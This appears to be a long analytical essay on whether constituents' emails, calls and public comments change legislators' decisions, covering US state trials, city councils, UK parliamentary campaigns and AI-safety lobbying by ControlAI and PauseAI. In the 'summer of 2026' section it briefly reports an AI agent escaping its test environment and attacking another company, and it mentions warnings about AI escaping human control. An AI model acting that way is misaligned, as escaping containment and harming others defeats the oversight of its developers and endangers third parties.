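The number of people an official represents varies widely, and local officials do not always represent fewer people than state or national ones. A member of New Hampshire's lower house has about 3,000 constituents, a member of Michigan's about 90,000, a British MP about 100,000 and a member of the US House about 760,000. Each of Los Angeles's 15 council members represents about 260,000 of the city's 3.9 million residents, so one caller is a smaller share of a council member's constituents there than of a Michigan state representative's.

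Offices also differ in who reads the mail. New Hampshire pays its legislators $100 a year and gives most of them no staff of their own, so an email probably reaches the person who votes. In Congress it reaches an aide who logs it. Bergan's estimate was larger in New Hampshire than in Michigan, which has a full-time legislature, as one would expect if messages have much less effect when staff handle them. But the 8-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, on the same rough assumptions as before, and the campaigns also differed in medium and subject.

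Parties have less influence over city councils. The political scientist Alexander Sahn said in an interview with the Metropolitan Abundance Project (2024), a pro-housing group, that most large American cities are heavily Democratic and that their politicians now divide mainly over housing and growth. In state legislatures, ideology strongly predicts votes on housing reform, but liberals support it more in California, Washington and Massachusetts, while conservatives support it more in Arizona and Montana. A state legislator can therefore have a firm ideological position on an issue that has no national party line.

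City councils vote unanimously far more often than Congress does. Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed recordings of more than 25,000 council meetings in 115 California cities between 2015 and 2024. They found that 87% of votes were unanimous and only about 1% failed. By their count, 10% of roll calls in recent Congresses had no recorded votes against. Even on land use and zoning, only about 7% of council votes were close enough for one member to tie or reverse the result.

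Researchers can seldom tell from a council's final vote whether contact mattered. Residents may have more influence earlier, while city staff are drafting a proposal or the council is deciding whether to take it up. They can at least request something specific, such as a pedestrian crossing, from the people who will decide on it. By contrast, a U.S. House member has one vote in 435 on a bill that may never reach the floor.

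### What would it take to match the state trials in Congress?

One way to apply the state results to Congress is to keep the number of messages per resident the same. New Hampshire's three emails per legislator equaled about one for every 1,000 residents of a lower-house district, and Michigan's 22 calls per legislator equaled one for every 4,100. The next table applies each rate to a US House district and compares the total with Fitch's estimate that each House office receives 1,100 to 1,500 constituent messages a week.

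| Campaign | Messages per legislator | Residents per message | Messages to a US House member at that rate | Share of a week's mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire emails | 3 | 1,000 | 760 | 51–69% |
| Michigan calls, smallest group | 22 | 4,100 | 185 | 12–17% |
| Michigan calls, middle group | 33 | 2,700 | 280 | 19–25% |
| Michigan calls, largest group | 65 | 1,400 | 550 | 37–50% |

The Michigan rates are for state representatives. State senators there have nearly three times as many constituents, so they received only about a third as many calls per resident. The Michigan firm spread its calls over two weeks. At the same pace, the smallest group's rate would bring a US House office about 93 calls a week, or 6% to 8% of its mail. That would probably put the bill in the office's mail report, but it wouldn't overwhelm the staff.

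Few groups could generate this many messages across the country. In the People's Vote experiment, about 3.4% of the supporters who received an email wrote to their MP. At that rate, a group would need about 22,000 supporters in a US House district to produce 760 messages, and about 5,500 to produce 185. CREDO Action's 3.5 million members would average 8,000 per district and send about 270 messages, close to the rate in Michigan's middle group. A group with 50,000 members nationwide could expect about four per district. People's Vote produced about one message per 10,000 residents, less than half the lowest Michigan rate, even though Brexit dominated British politics at the time.

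### Why the effect need not scale

The trials do not show that the effect of contact depends on the number of messages per resident. The flat response in Michigan suggests that legislators react to whether anyone has called, rather than how many. If so, 22 calls might be enough in Congress too. It is also possible that no number would be enough, because congressional offices always get calls about something.

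Legislators may instead respond to how unusual the messages are, and 760 emails to a member of Congress might look like an ordinary advocacy campaign. To scale a campaign this way, a group would need to know how much mail state legislators normally receive, but there seem to be no reliable counts. If legislators judge a message mainly by whether they trust its source, as Cluverius argues, a group couldn't make up for a larger district by sending more mail.

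Congress may also have a smaller share of persuadable legislators. Suppose 40% of Michigan's legislators had no firm view on the anti-bullying bill and the calls won over 30% of them, producing the 12-point effect. If only 10% of US House members were undecided on a bill and calls won over the same proportion, the effect would be 3 points. A campaign could make up some of the difference by contacting only undecided members, if it could identify them.

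Contact may work better on Congress when its effect depends on an office looking into a problem, because members of Congress have staff to do this. A legislative assistant in Washington can spend a day on a constituent's complaint, but a New Hampshire legislator with another job may not have the time. Professional staff may therefore make it easier for a single letter to lead to a bill, although they may also make it harder for a few messages to change a vote.

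### What sets a state legislator's agenda

State legislators seem to pay attention to the issues their constituents raise, according to research by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics. For *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), the researchers collected more than 122 million tweets from politicians, news outlets and members of the public in several states. They used an AI classifier to identify each tweet's topic, then tracked whose interests state legislators followed in 2018 and 2021.

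Legislators responded most consistently to the public in their state, especially to partisans who followed state politics closely. They also took up issues that members of Congress were discussing. Local news outlets had a moderate influence, and the researchers found no substantial influence from Presidents Trump and Biden or from national outlets such as CNN and Fox News.

This study is large but observational. If a flood leads both residents and legislators to tweet about drainage, and residents do so first, legislators will appear to be following them. The results are consistent with constituents being able to put an issue on the agenda, but tweeting about an issue doesn't commit a legislator to a position on it.

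Contact with a member of Congress may also affect state politics, which complicates the comparison between levels. If constituents' letters lead a member to take up an issue, a state legislator may take it up because the member did. A study that looked only at the member's votes would miss this effect.

### Who speaks at local meetings

Local officials hear from residents in person more regularly than legislators do. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2018) cites a survey in which almost half of mayors named neighbourhood meetings as one of their top two ways of learning constituents' views. To find out whose views officials hear this way, Einstein and colleagues collected the minutes of planning and zoning board meetings on housing in 97 cities and towns around Boston from 2015 to 2017, and looked up the speakers in the voter file.

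The speakers were older than other voters, and more likely to be men, homeowners and long-standing residents. Almost two-thirds opposed the new housing under discussion, and they were much more hostile to housing than voters in a statewide ballot on affordable housing. However, the ballot was about a general policy and the meetings were about particular buildings, and Einstein and colleagues expect people who favour affordable housing in principle to oppose specific projects near them. The gap therefore reflects both who came to the meetings and the difference between supporting housing in general and accepting it nearby.

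Massachusetts law may help explain who comes to hearings. A town must send notice of a hearing to the owners of land next to or directly opposite the site, and to their neighbours within 300 feet. It takes the names from the property tax list, so the letter goes to owners rather than tenants. People who might move into the new building often live in another town and may never hear of the meeting. A project's drawbacks also fall on a few neighbours, while its benefits are spread thinly over everyone looking for a home. The same reasoning probably applies to other large developments, including data centres.

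In California, Martin and Venugopal found similar but smaller gaps at council meetings, which cover every kind of city business. They matched more than 100,000 speakers to voter records and compared them with other registered voters:

| | Speakers | Other registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Women | 47.8% | 52.6% |
| Democrats | 53.7% | 48.2% |
| White, not Hispanic | 62.3% | 45.9% |
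| Homeowners | 74.0% | 70.3% |

Only about one in 1,000 registered voters speaks at a council meeting in a given year. An average meeting has about 17 public speakers and seven items that draw comment, which is two or three speakers per item if each person speaks on one. A small group that brings five members will therefore usually outnumber the other speakers on its item. Councils probably know this, because most speakers have spoken before.

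Making it easier to speak doesn't seem to make the speakers much more representative. During the pandemic, 96 of the 115 cities let people comment live by video or telephone, and 61 of them later went back to in-person comments only. Ending remote access reduced the number of speakers but did not clearly change who they were, except for some change in their ages.

### Do public comments change planning decisions?

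Sahn used the minutes of San Francisco's Planning Commission to study whether these speakers get what they ask for. The commission's appointed members decide whether developers may depart from the zoning rules. An early version of the study covered 9,701 agenda items at 963 hearings between 1998 and 2022, according to California YIMBY's *Stacking the Deck* (2022). The later version analysed about 42,500 comments and matched roughly half of the speakers to public records, according to the group's *Unrepresentative Sample* (2024). California YIMBY campaigns for more housing and wants to limit the power of these hearings, so it has an interest in showing that they matter.

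Projects were more likely to win approval when they drew more favourable comments, and more likely to be delayed or blocked when they drew more opposition. Sahn called the relationship "pretty strong" in the interview. He wasn't certain whether opponents' comments counted for more than supporters'.

As with the letters to California committees, the comments may not have caused the decisions, because a popular plan may attract praise and win approval on its merits. The commissioners' decisions matched the preferences of white speakers and neighbourhood groups more closely than those of other speakers and pro-housing groups. The commissioners may have deferred to the white speakers and neighbourhood groups, or they may already have agreed with them. The minutes don't show which explanation is right, and Sahn doesn't claim to establish a causal effect.

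Developers' decisions before the hearing make the correlation even harder to interpret. Sahn told the Metropolitan Abundance Project that San Francisco's developers hire consultants, talk to likely opponents and propose what they think can pass. If a neighbourhood group persuades a developer to remove two storeys and then speaks in favour at the hearing, the correlation overstates the effect of speaking, because the group's influence came from the private talks. Developers may also abandon the projects that neighbours would fight hardest. Those projects never reach the commission, so the correlation understates the neighbours' power.

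The commission's vote also doesn't reflect much of what opponents achieve. Commissioners seldom block a project, Sahn said, and more often slow it down, shrink it or get some benefit for the neighbourhood. A better measure would be how a project changed between its first application and its approval, for example in the number of homes.

Cities ended remote public comment at different times between 2021 and 2024, which lets researchers study whether speakers influence councils or only agree with them. Ending it reduced the number of speakers without directly changing the projects before the council. If these councils then approved different things from councils in similar cities that kept remote comment, the speakers had probably been influencing them. Comparing votes would reveal little because nearly all are unanimous, but comparing changes to projects might reveal more.

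Officials might listen to regular speakers because they fear their influence at the next election. Turnout in local elections is low, and a trusted neighbourhood leader may sway a couple of hundred votes. Sahn considers it an open question whether opponents of a building remember, years later, how each politician voted on it. In *Public Commenting and Accountability*, Sahn and Simko set out to test this by recontacting people who had spoken at meetings and asking whether they recall their own position and the outcome, and whether it affects how they intend to vote.

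### Do local officials answer more often?

City and state officials can be compared directly on their replies to email, though not on their positions. In October 2014 Joshua Kalla, Frances Rosenbluth and Dawn Teele emailed 8,189 officials, posing as students who wanted advice on a career in politics. The experiment, which forms the first chapter of Kalla's dissertation, mainly tested whether officials treated women differently.

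Overall, 26% of officials answered. The chapter gives reply rates of 27% for local officials and 26% for state officials, although its detailed results imply about 25.5% and 27%. Either way, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Local officials were somewhat more helpful. They wrote longer replies, and 8% to 9% of them gave substantive advice, compared with 5% to 6% of state officials.

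The students never said that they lived in the official's district, and a request for career advice poses no political risk to an official. British MPs seem to answer far more often. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues cite an experiment by Habel and Birch in which 91% of emails to MPs received a reply. MPs have staff who answer letters, and their constituents expect replies, so the high rate may mostly reflect good office organisation.

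### Parliaments where the party decides the vote

In a parliamentary system, the government needs the support of a majority of members to stay in office. Party leaders therefore have strong reasons to insist on unity, and they can reward loyal members with ministerial posts. An MP who gets 200 emails against a government bill may agree with them and still vote for it.

*Who Is the Ultimate Boss of Legislators* (2020), a working paper published by the think tank IREF, uses direct observations of what parties, interest groups and constituents wanted to compare their influence on legislators' decisions. It estimates that politicians gave constituents' preferences a weight of only 10.0%, holding the other two constant. Parties had the greatest weight, followed by interest groups.

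Even with this low weight, a legislator who follows the party will often vote as constituents wish, because the three sets of preferences tended to agree. The estimate doesn't measure the effect of contact, since a legislator may give more weight to constituents who write than to those who don't. The researchers also found that a politician's own ideology played no substantial role, whereas Matsusaka found that it was the main explanation for votes in American states. The difference may reflect the power of parties, or it may arise because people join the party they agree with, so a measure of the party's position already captures most of their ideology. Unlike Rasmussen and Otjes's study of survey answers from Danish and Dutch politicians, this one examined actual decisions, but it lacked random assignment.

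Contact may change votes by changing the party's position rather than by getting MPs to defy it. If enough MPs warn their leaders that a policy is unpopular at home, the leaders may change the party's line, and nearly all its members will then change their votes. A study that compares members of the same party would miss this effect, and the IREF method would count it as party influence. Turnbull-Dugarte and colleagues mention a possible example, the 2008 Climate Change Act. Carter and Childs credit Friends of the Earth's campaign to get voters to lobby their MPs with a pivotal role in winning parliamentary support for it. But the main parties all supported the Act, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lobbying from that of competition between the parties.

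Brexit was a harder issue for constituents to influence by writing to their MPs, partly because the 2016 referendum had already given MPs a good measure of local opinion. An MP whose constituents had mostly voted to leave the European Union had little reason to think that emails asking for a second referendum reflected what the constituency wanted. The People's Vote emails mobilised supporters more effectively in areas with more support for Brexit, so the campaign produced the most mail per supporter where it had the least support.

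British voters also seem to know little about their own MP's position, which weakens any threat to punish the MP at the next election. In a survey, 36% said they didn't know where their MP stood on Brexit. Among people in Conservative-held seats who thought they knew, only a third were right. The People's Vote campaign told half of the supporters it emailed that their MP had not backed a second referendum. On average this made them no more likely to write, although it did encourage previous donors.

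MPs moved closer to backing a second referendum in the spring of 2019, before the experiment. In two rounds of Commons votes on alternatives to the government's Brexit deal, the proposal lost by 27 votes on 27 March and by 12 on 1 April. People's Vote was lobbying MPs at the time, but the parties' positions were also changing, so the shift can't be credited to the campaign.

The best opportunity for a trial of contact in Britain would be a free vote, when the parties let MPs decide for themselves. A campaign could ask its supporters to write to a random half of MPs, then compare how the two halves voted. With about 640 voting MPs and an evenly split House, the trial could reliably detect an effect of about 11 percentage points, slightly smaller than the one Bergan and Cole estimated in Michigan. Randomizing within each party would allow it to detect a somewhat smaller effect.

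## What has constituent contact achieved on AI policy so far?

Britain also has the best-documented campaign on AI. ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because it thinks superintelligence could wipe out humanity. Its staff lobby politicians directly by briefing them one to one and asking them to sign a statement. It also does grassroots lobbying through a web tool that helps people email their representatives. Apart from one experiment with emails to legislators, most of the evidence on AI policy comes from campaigns like this one, which count their own results.

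The statement reports that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it asks the UK to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

### ControlAI's figures

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), reported its results up to January 2026, and ControlAI and others have since published higher numbers:

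| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| UK lawmakers backing the statement | over 110 (January 2026) | more than 125 (July 2026) |
| UK briefings | 140 first briefings (February 2026) | over 160 meetings (May 2026) |
| Share of those briefed who then signed | about half (January 2026) | 48.5% (May 2026) |
| Lawmakers briefed in all countries | over 200 (January 2026) | 279 (March 2026) |
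| Messages sent to lawmakers through its tools | over 160,000 (January 2026) | over 195,000 (mid-2026) |

Of the 125 supporters in May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About 46 were therefore MPs, or 7% of the Commons. Members of the Lords are unelected and represent no area, so they have no constituents. Constituent contact can have won over at most the other 80 or so supporters.

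The campaign passed 100 supporters in December 2025, about a year after it began briefing systematically, which is roughly eight a month. It added about 25 in the next five months, or five a month. Leticia García Martínez, who gave the 140 first briefings, nevertheless describes the message as spreading "faster and faster". Supporters may have become more vocal while new signatures slowed, and in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* she points mainly to speeches, articles and questions to ministers.

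### How many supporters did the emails win?

Constituent emails led very few parliamentarians to sign, according to an assessment on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. lgonza and a co-author report that ControlAI's UK subscribers had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026, and estimate that these alone led about 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign. That is 4% to 8% of the supporters, or one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. They attribute most of the other signatures to the briefings.

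The post's main text gives no method for the estimate. Its data on the campaign come from ControlAI's report and staff, so the campaign probably supplied the figure, perhaps by counting politicians who signed after an email without a briefing. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI had a chance to comment on the draft. The writers disclose all of this. They name no funder for the assessment, which concludes that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. ControlAI's backers include the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, according to Particle.news' *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Urge Binding Controls on Frontier AI*.

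The estimate could be too high or too low. An MP who got a dozen emails, agreed to a briefing because of them and then signed would be counted as a success for the briefing. García Martínez says something like this happened, with emails making the problem more salient and colleagues' support making it easier for MPs to get involved. But an MP who signed after an email may have been about to sign anyway.

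The briefings can't account for all the other signatures either. Even if all 160 meetings were with different politicians who hadn't yet signed, a 48.5% success rate would give about 78 of the 125 signatures. Subtracting those and the 5 to 10 credited to constituents leaves around 40 that neither briefings nor constituents' emails explain. Some of these supporters may have responded to an email from ControlAI itself. Others probably followed a colleague, since García Martínez reports that existing supporters began introducing new ones once the campaign had 40 or 50 supporters.

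If all 10,000 emails had gone to MPs, each would have received about 15 over sixteen months. Five to ten new signatures among 650 MPs would be an effect of about 1 percentage point, compared with the 20 points Bergan estimated for about three emails per legislator in New Hampshire. The outcomes differ, though, because legislators have to choose in a roll call, while an MP can ignore a request to sign something without anyone noticing. ControlAI also had no comparison group of MPs whose constituents didn't write, so the 1 point isn't a measured effect like Bergan's.

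### What a signature shows

Signing the statement meant taking a public position that carried some political risk. When ControlAI showed the wording to some MPs and staff, they warned that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than 100 politicians from several parties signed it.

The wording commits signatories to less than the campaign's aims might suggest. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said. The statement ends by asking for regulation that Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is asking the government to do what the MP stood for election on. It doesn't mention a ban, name a bill or promise a vote. The sentence on superintelligence and security goes furthest, but a politician could agree with it while believing that such systems are a century away.

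Some supporters have publicly done more than sign. *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (LabourList, 2025), an article by one of them, argued that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models, was well placed to become the regulator. An article under a politician's name takes more effort than a signature and is harder to disown.

The success rate is a poor guide to how persuasive the briefings were, because it covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting. Suppose ControlAI invited 1,000 politicians, 150 of whom were already worried about powerful AI. If half of the worried politicians and one in ten of the others accept, there are 160 meetings. If every worried politician then signs and nobody else does, the success rate is 47%, almost exactly what ControlAI reports, even though no briefing changed anyone's mind. Miotti says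 many of the politicians ControlAI actually briefed had never heard the argument before, so the briefings must have given them new information. But it is impossible to say how many would have agreed just as readily after reading a newspaper article.

ControlAI set out to contact every UK lawmaker, so it could have measured what this contact achieved with almost no extra effort by inviting them in random order. Comparing public statements by politicians invited early with statements by those still waiting would have shown the effect of being invited, whether or not the politician accepted.

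The assessment instead compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places it at or near the top for speed. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months, nearly twice as many as ControlAI has in a longer time, though on a far more familiar issue. García Martínez also dates ControlAI's first briefings to September 2024, three months before the start date the assessment uses, so the campaign may have been slower than the assessment suggests.

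Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, the climate campaign that began in 2005, relied much more on constituents than ControlAI's UK campaign has. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 20 times the number of emails sent in ControlAI's campaign, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion. Signing a motion commits an MP to little, but a climate change bill followed within 18 months and became law in 2008. If constituents' messages have done little for ControlAI in Britain, one reason may be that there have been few of them.

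### What happened in Parliament

Parliament now discusses superintelligence regularly. On 10 December 2025 MPs debated AI safety in Westminster Hall, a side chamber where they can't call a vote (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that existing law, including data protection, equality and competition rules, already covered many uses of AI (Parallel Parliament, *AI Safety*, 2025).

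Two debates in the Lords followed in January 2026. Lord Fairfax opened one by thanking ControlAI for its help with his speech, then asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Several other speakers had signed ControlAI's statement. The debate's formal question, however, cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about AI systems that might escape human control. A member who questioned the government later that month quoted the same warning, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*.

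ControlAI then helped to draft new clause 12, an amendment to a cyber security bill. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, tabled it in March 2026 with the backing of 11 MPs from three parties. The amendment would have allowed ministers to acquire powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened catastrophic harm. It would also have required a report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including superintelligent AI (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026).

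The Commons debated new clause 12 on 16 June alongside many others. MPs voted on three amendments that day and rejected the first, on digital sovereignty, by 255 votes to 77, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It is unclear whether the clause was one of the three. With a majority of that size, the government could have defeated any amendment it opposed.

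In September, Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence in the UK. ControlAI wrote this one too. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and seldom have government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's bill. The government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*), and the Commons was due to debate it again on 13 November.

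The letter is better evidence of a change of position than the statement, because it backs a specific bill that the government opposes. If all the letter's signatories had signed the earlier statement, about three-quarters of ControlAI's Westminster supporters moved within months from asking for regulation to asking for a ban. García Martínez says this shift was planned, to deepen the conversation once politicians understood the issue.

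ControlAI's work closely resembles the lobbying Hall and Deardorff describe, in which a group helps its allies by doing some of their work. It supplied a speech, an amendment and a bill. The politicians who used them already agreed with ControlAI, though some did only because it had briefed them. Constituents' emails may have made it easier for MPs to spend time on a subject that few voters raise in person.

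### The summer of 2026

Security incidents also pushed AI up the agenda. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had escaped its test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported several such incidents that summer. Sobel's bill and the letter to Burnham came within days of that statement.

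ControlAI had its 125 supporters by early May, before these incidents, so the incidents can't explain the signatures. They may well explain why dozens of politicians were willing to back a ban in September. García Martínez, writing before the summer, had already named two outside causes: sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate, and the visible speed of AI development.

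In November a Commons committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report that listed gaps in AI regulation and said recent incidents had damaged trust in the technology. The next day, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to open a debate on regulating advanced AI, the first on the subject in the main Commons chamber according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026).

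Then on 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that humans must stay in control of AI. He set out four principles, on human control, transparency, independent checks on developers and steering AI towards good uses, but didn't propose a ban. He credited a letter from the AI Security Institute, talks with other leaders and talks with AI companies, some of which had told him they too were becoming worried (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

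Prime ministers have reasons to credit experts rather than campaigners, so this account may leave something out. But it is consistent with the assessment's finding that, from late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 meetings on AI with companies and their allies, and about one with ControlAI. The campaign works on backbenchers, who can raise a subject and embarrass a government but don't set its policy.

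### PauseAI's volunteers

PauseAI UK campaigns for a worldwide pause in AI development and focuses more on volunteers than ControlAI does. By its own account, it costs about £100,000 a year to run. It encourages members to form local groups and visit their MPs together, and it aims to have 20 volunteers in every constituency who will email the MP and turn up in person.

In August 2025, PauseAI UK published an open letter, signed by 63 UK politicians, that criticised Google DeepMind for breaking its safety commitments. The company had not let the AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, it gave the institute early access to its next model. PauseAI UK thinks its letter was at least part of the reason, but Google may have already planned this. The change was also in a company's behaviour, not in any legislator's position.

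PauseAI UK also says it proposed the Westminster Hall debate, sent every MP a briefing note and drafted some of the speeches. Several MPs who had signed its letter spoke in the debate. As with ControlAI, this is direct lobbying, even when volunteers do the work. Its largest march, organised jointly with another group in February 2026, drew about 300 people, fewer than one for every two constituencies. The plan for 20 volunteers per MP would resemble the Michigan trial's smallest phone campaign, with visits added, but the organisation is far from being able to test it.

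### Bills in the US Congress

Most of ControlAI's messages went to American politicians. By January 2026 about 30,000 people had sent the 160,000 messages, with no more than about 10,000 coming from British subscribers. If Americans divided the other 150,000 equally between their representative and two senators, each House office received about 115 on average in just over a year, or two a week. Matching even the lowest rate of calls in Michigan would take about 93 a week.

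Offices differed widely from the average, and a few may have heard from dozens of people at once. A member with no view on superintelligence might also notice a handful of messages if nobody had raised the subject before. But ControlAI's summary of its US work lists only messages and briefings, with no votes or cosponsors won. Its briefings had reached over 100 members of Congress and staff.

Two bills give supporters something specific to ask for. One is the AI Kill Switch Act, which has sponsors in both parties and would require AI companies to keep the technical means to slow or shut down their models, report serious incidents and submit systems for testing before release. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, with content supplied by ControlAI, gives callers a script asking their representative to cosponsor the bill. Cosponsorship is a good request because it is public, dated and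 within one member's power. The effect of calls on cosponsorship would also be easy to study if the organisers recorded which offices got calls and when.

The other is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence, which has not become law. Sanders's position doesn't follow the usual divide between left and right, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That leaves more members without a party line to follow. However, Pinsent Masons thought the bill unlikely to get far because the Republican majority in Congress and the Trump administration favour faster AI development.

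As in Britain, the incidents of 2026 make it hard to tell what campaigners achieved. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes lawmakers of both parties proposing AI policies amid concern about developers losing control of their models. A member who cosponsors the Kill Switch Act after ten calls may be responding to the same news as the callers rather than to the calls.

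Federal preemption, which would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, has come closest to passing. In May 2025 the House approved a moratorium on nearly all state and local AI regulation in a large budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republicans tried to put a new version into the annual defence bill that November, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*.

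The Senate's 99 to 1 vote on the moratorium can't show whether calls mattered, because senators whose constituents phoned constantly voted the same way as senators who heard nothing. Constituent pressure may have worked earlier, while senators were deciding what they could accept, but state officials were also objecting then because the moratorium would have overridden their own laws. On a later federal bill that includes preemption, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* argues that AI safety advocates won't decide whether it passes.

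The states have gone further than Congress. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. The laws show that majorities in those legislatures were willing to act, but not whether constituents influenced the votes.

### Data centres

A much larger local movement opposes the data centres that house AI systems. Opponents complain about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Residents can see the site and the charges on their electricity bills, and they can identify the council that will decide on the permit.

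Campaigners on AI risk have no request as simple as asking a councillor to refuse a planning application, and an MP asked to prevent extinction has no obvious first step. One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to say, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She says superintelligence can feel overwhelming and distant compared with a specific local complaint such as a poor bus service. Since then she has tried to bring up practical next steps earlier in meetings.

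Like new housing, a data centre mainly burdens a few neighbours. The harm that ControlAI fears is uncertain and in the future, and it would affect everyone, so no group has more reason than another to turn up. People who write about it are giving up time for something they can't see, and a legislator's office might take them more seriously for that or might think them eccentric.

Campaigns against data centres and campaigns for AI safety overlap less than they seem to. ControlAI says it does not support moratoriums on data centres, because they don't address the risk from superintelligence. Someone who phones a councillor about noise from cooling fans may have no opinion on superintelligence. If an aide logs that call under "AI" along with calls about AI safety, it would be mistakenly counted as support for an AI safety bill. Local fights over data centres could still help AI safety campaigners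 indirectly, if they give legislators a reason to learn about the industry and take a position on it.

In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). These were votes by the public, so they don't show whether contact changed any official's position. In some places, residents may have used the ballot because their officials would not listen. The results do show officials which side their voters are on, more reliably than phone calls could, but officials don't always act on that information, as the wolf-hunting vote in Alaska showed.

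## Do the findings carry over to a technical subject such as AI risk?

Parents who call a legislator about an anti-bullying bill often know firsthand what bullying does to a child, but few people who write to one about AI risk have similar experience of it. Nobody seems to have tested whether constituents' messages about AI change votes. In the closest experiment, a think tank sent the emails and researchers recorded which offices clicked on the links.

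### Emails about AI to 7,300 legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, describe an experiment they ran in late 2021 with a nonpartisan AI think tank. They emailed one of six versions of a message, chosen at random, to each of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. Some versions included a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. The control versions gave only background on the think tank and a link to its website. The emails also varied in whether they emphasized technological competition or ethics.

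An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar on AI policy, or attended the webinar. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, according to *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the academic paper on the experiment. Legislators were as interested in ethics as in economics, whatever their party.

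These increases are relative, so if 5% of offices had responded to the control emails, 6.4% would have responded to expert information and 6.7% to a story. With about 2,400 offices in each group, the 0.3-point gap between stories and expert information would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. The experiment therefore can't show which of the two works better, only that both drew more responses than an organisation's description of itself.

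A click shows only that someone in the office, possibly an intern, paid attention. Schiff and Schiff did not record whether anyone cosponsored a bill or voted differently, and the sender was a think tank that did not represent the district. The result is therefore evidence about whether a message can get AI onto an office's agenda, but not about what the office does next. The stories were also about facial recognition and rivalry with China, so we don't know how offices would have treated an email about human extinction.

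Offices engaged more in states whose legislatures had more staff and longer sessions, and in states with little experience of AI legislation. The second pattern suggests that legislators are most curious before their state has acted, although states differ in many other ways. Several large states have passed AI laws since 2021, so fewer offices are still at that stage.

Trials on other subjects have had broadly similar results. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails. The emails went to "legislative champions" who were already interested in the subject. *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* (Purtle, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) found that Democratic and Republican state legislators responded differently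 to the evidence in emails about behavioural health. The lack of a party difference in 2021 may therefore be due more to how new AI was than to how legislators read their email.

### Do officials accept what experts tell them?

If legislators follow experts on technical questions, a campaign might do better to send them an expert than a hundred constituents. Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, gave local and state policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. The findings suited Republicans in some debates and Democrats in others, and officials moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards the evidence either way. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran the analysis and got nearly identical results. That makes a serious coding error unlikely, but it isn't independent evidence because it used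 the same survey.

Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a later online experiment by Bergan and colleagues with 232 elected local officials. Each official saw strong or weak evidence on two of four policies: rent control, cash assistance, stand-your-ground laws and focused deterrence, a way of reducing crime. Strong evidence came from several large studies, and weak evidence from a single small study or an anecdote. Strong evidence raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale, and weak evidence barely changed it.

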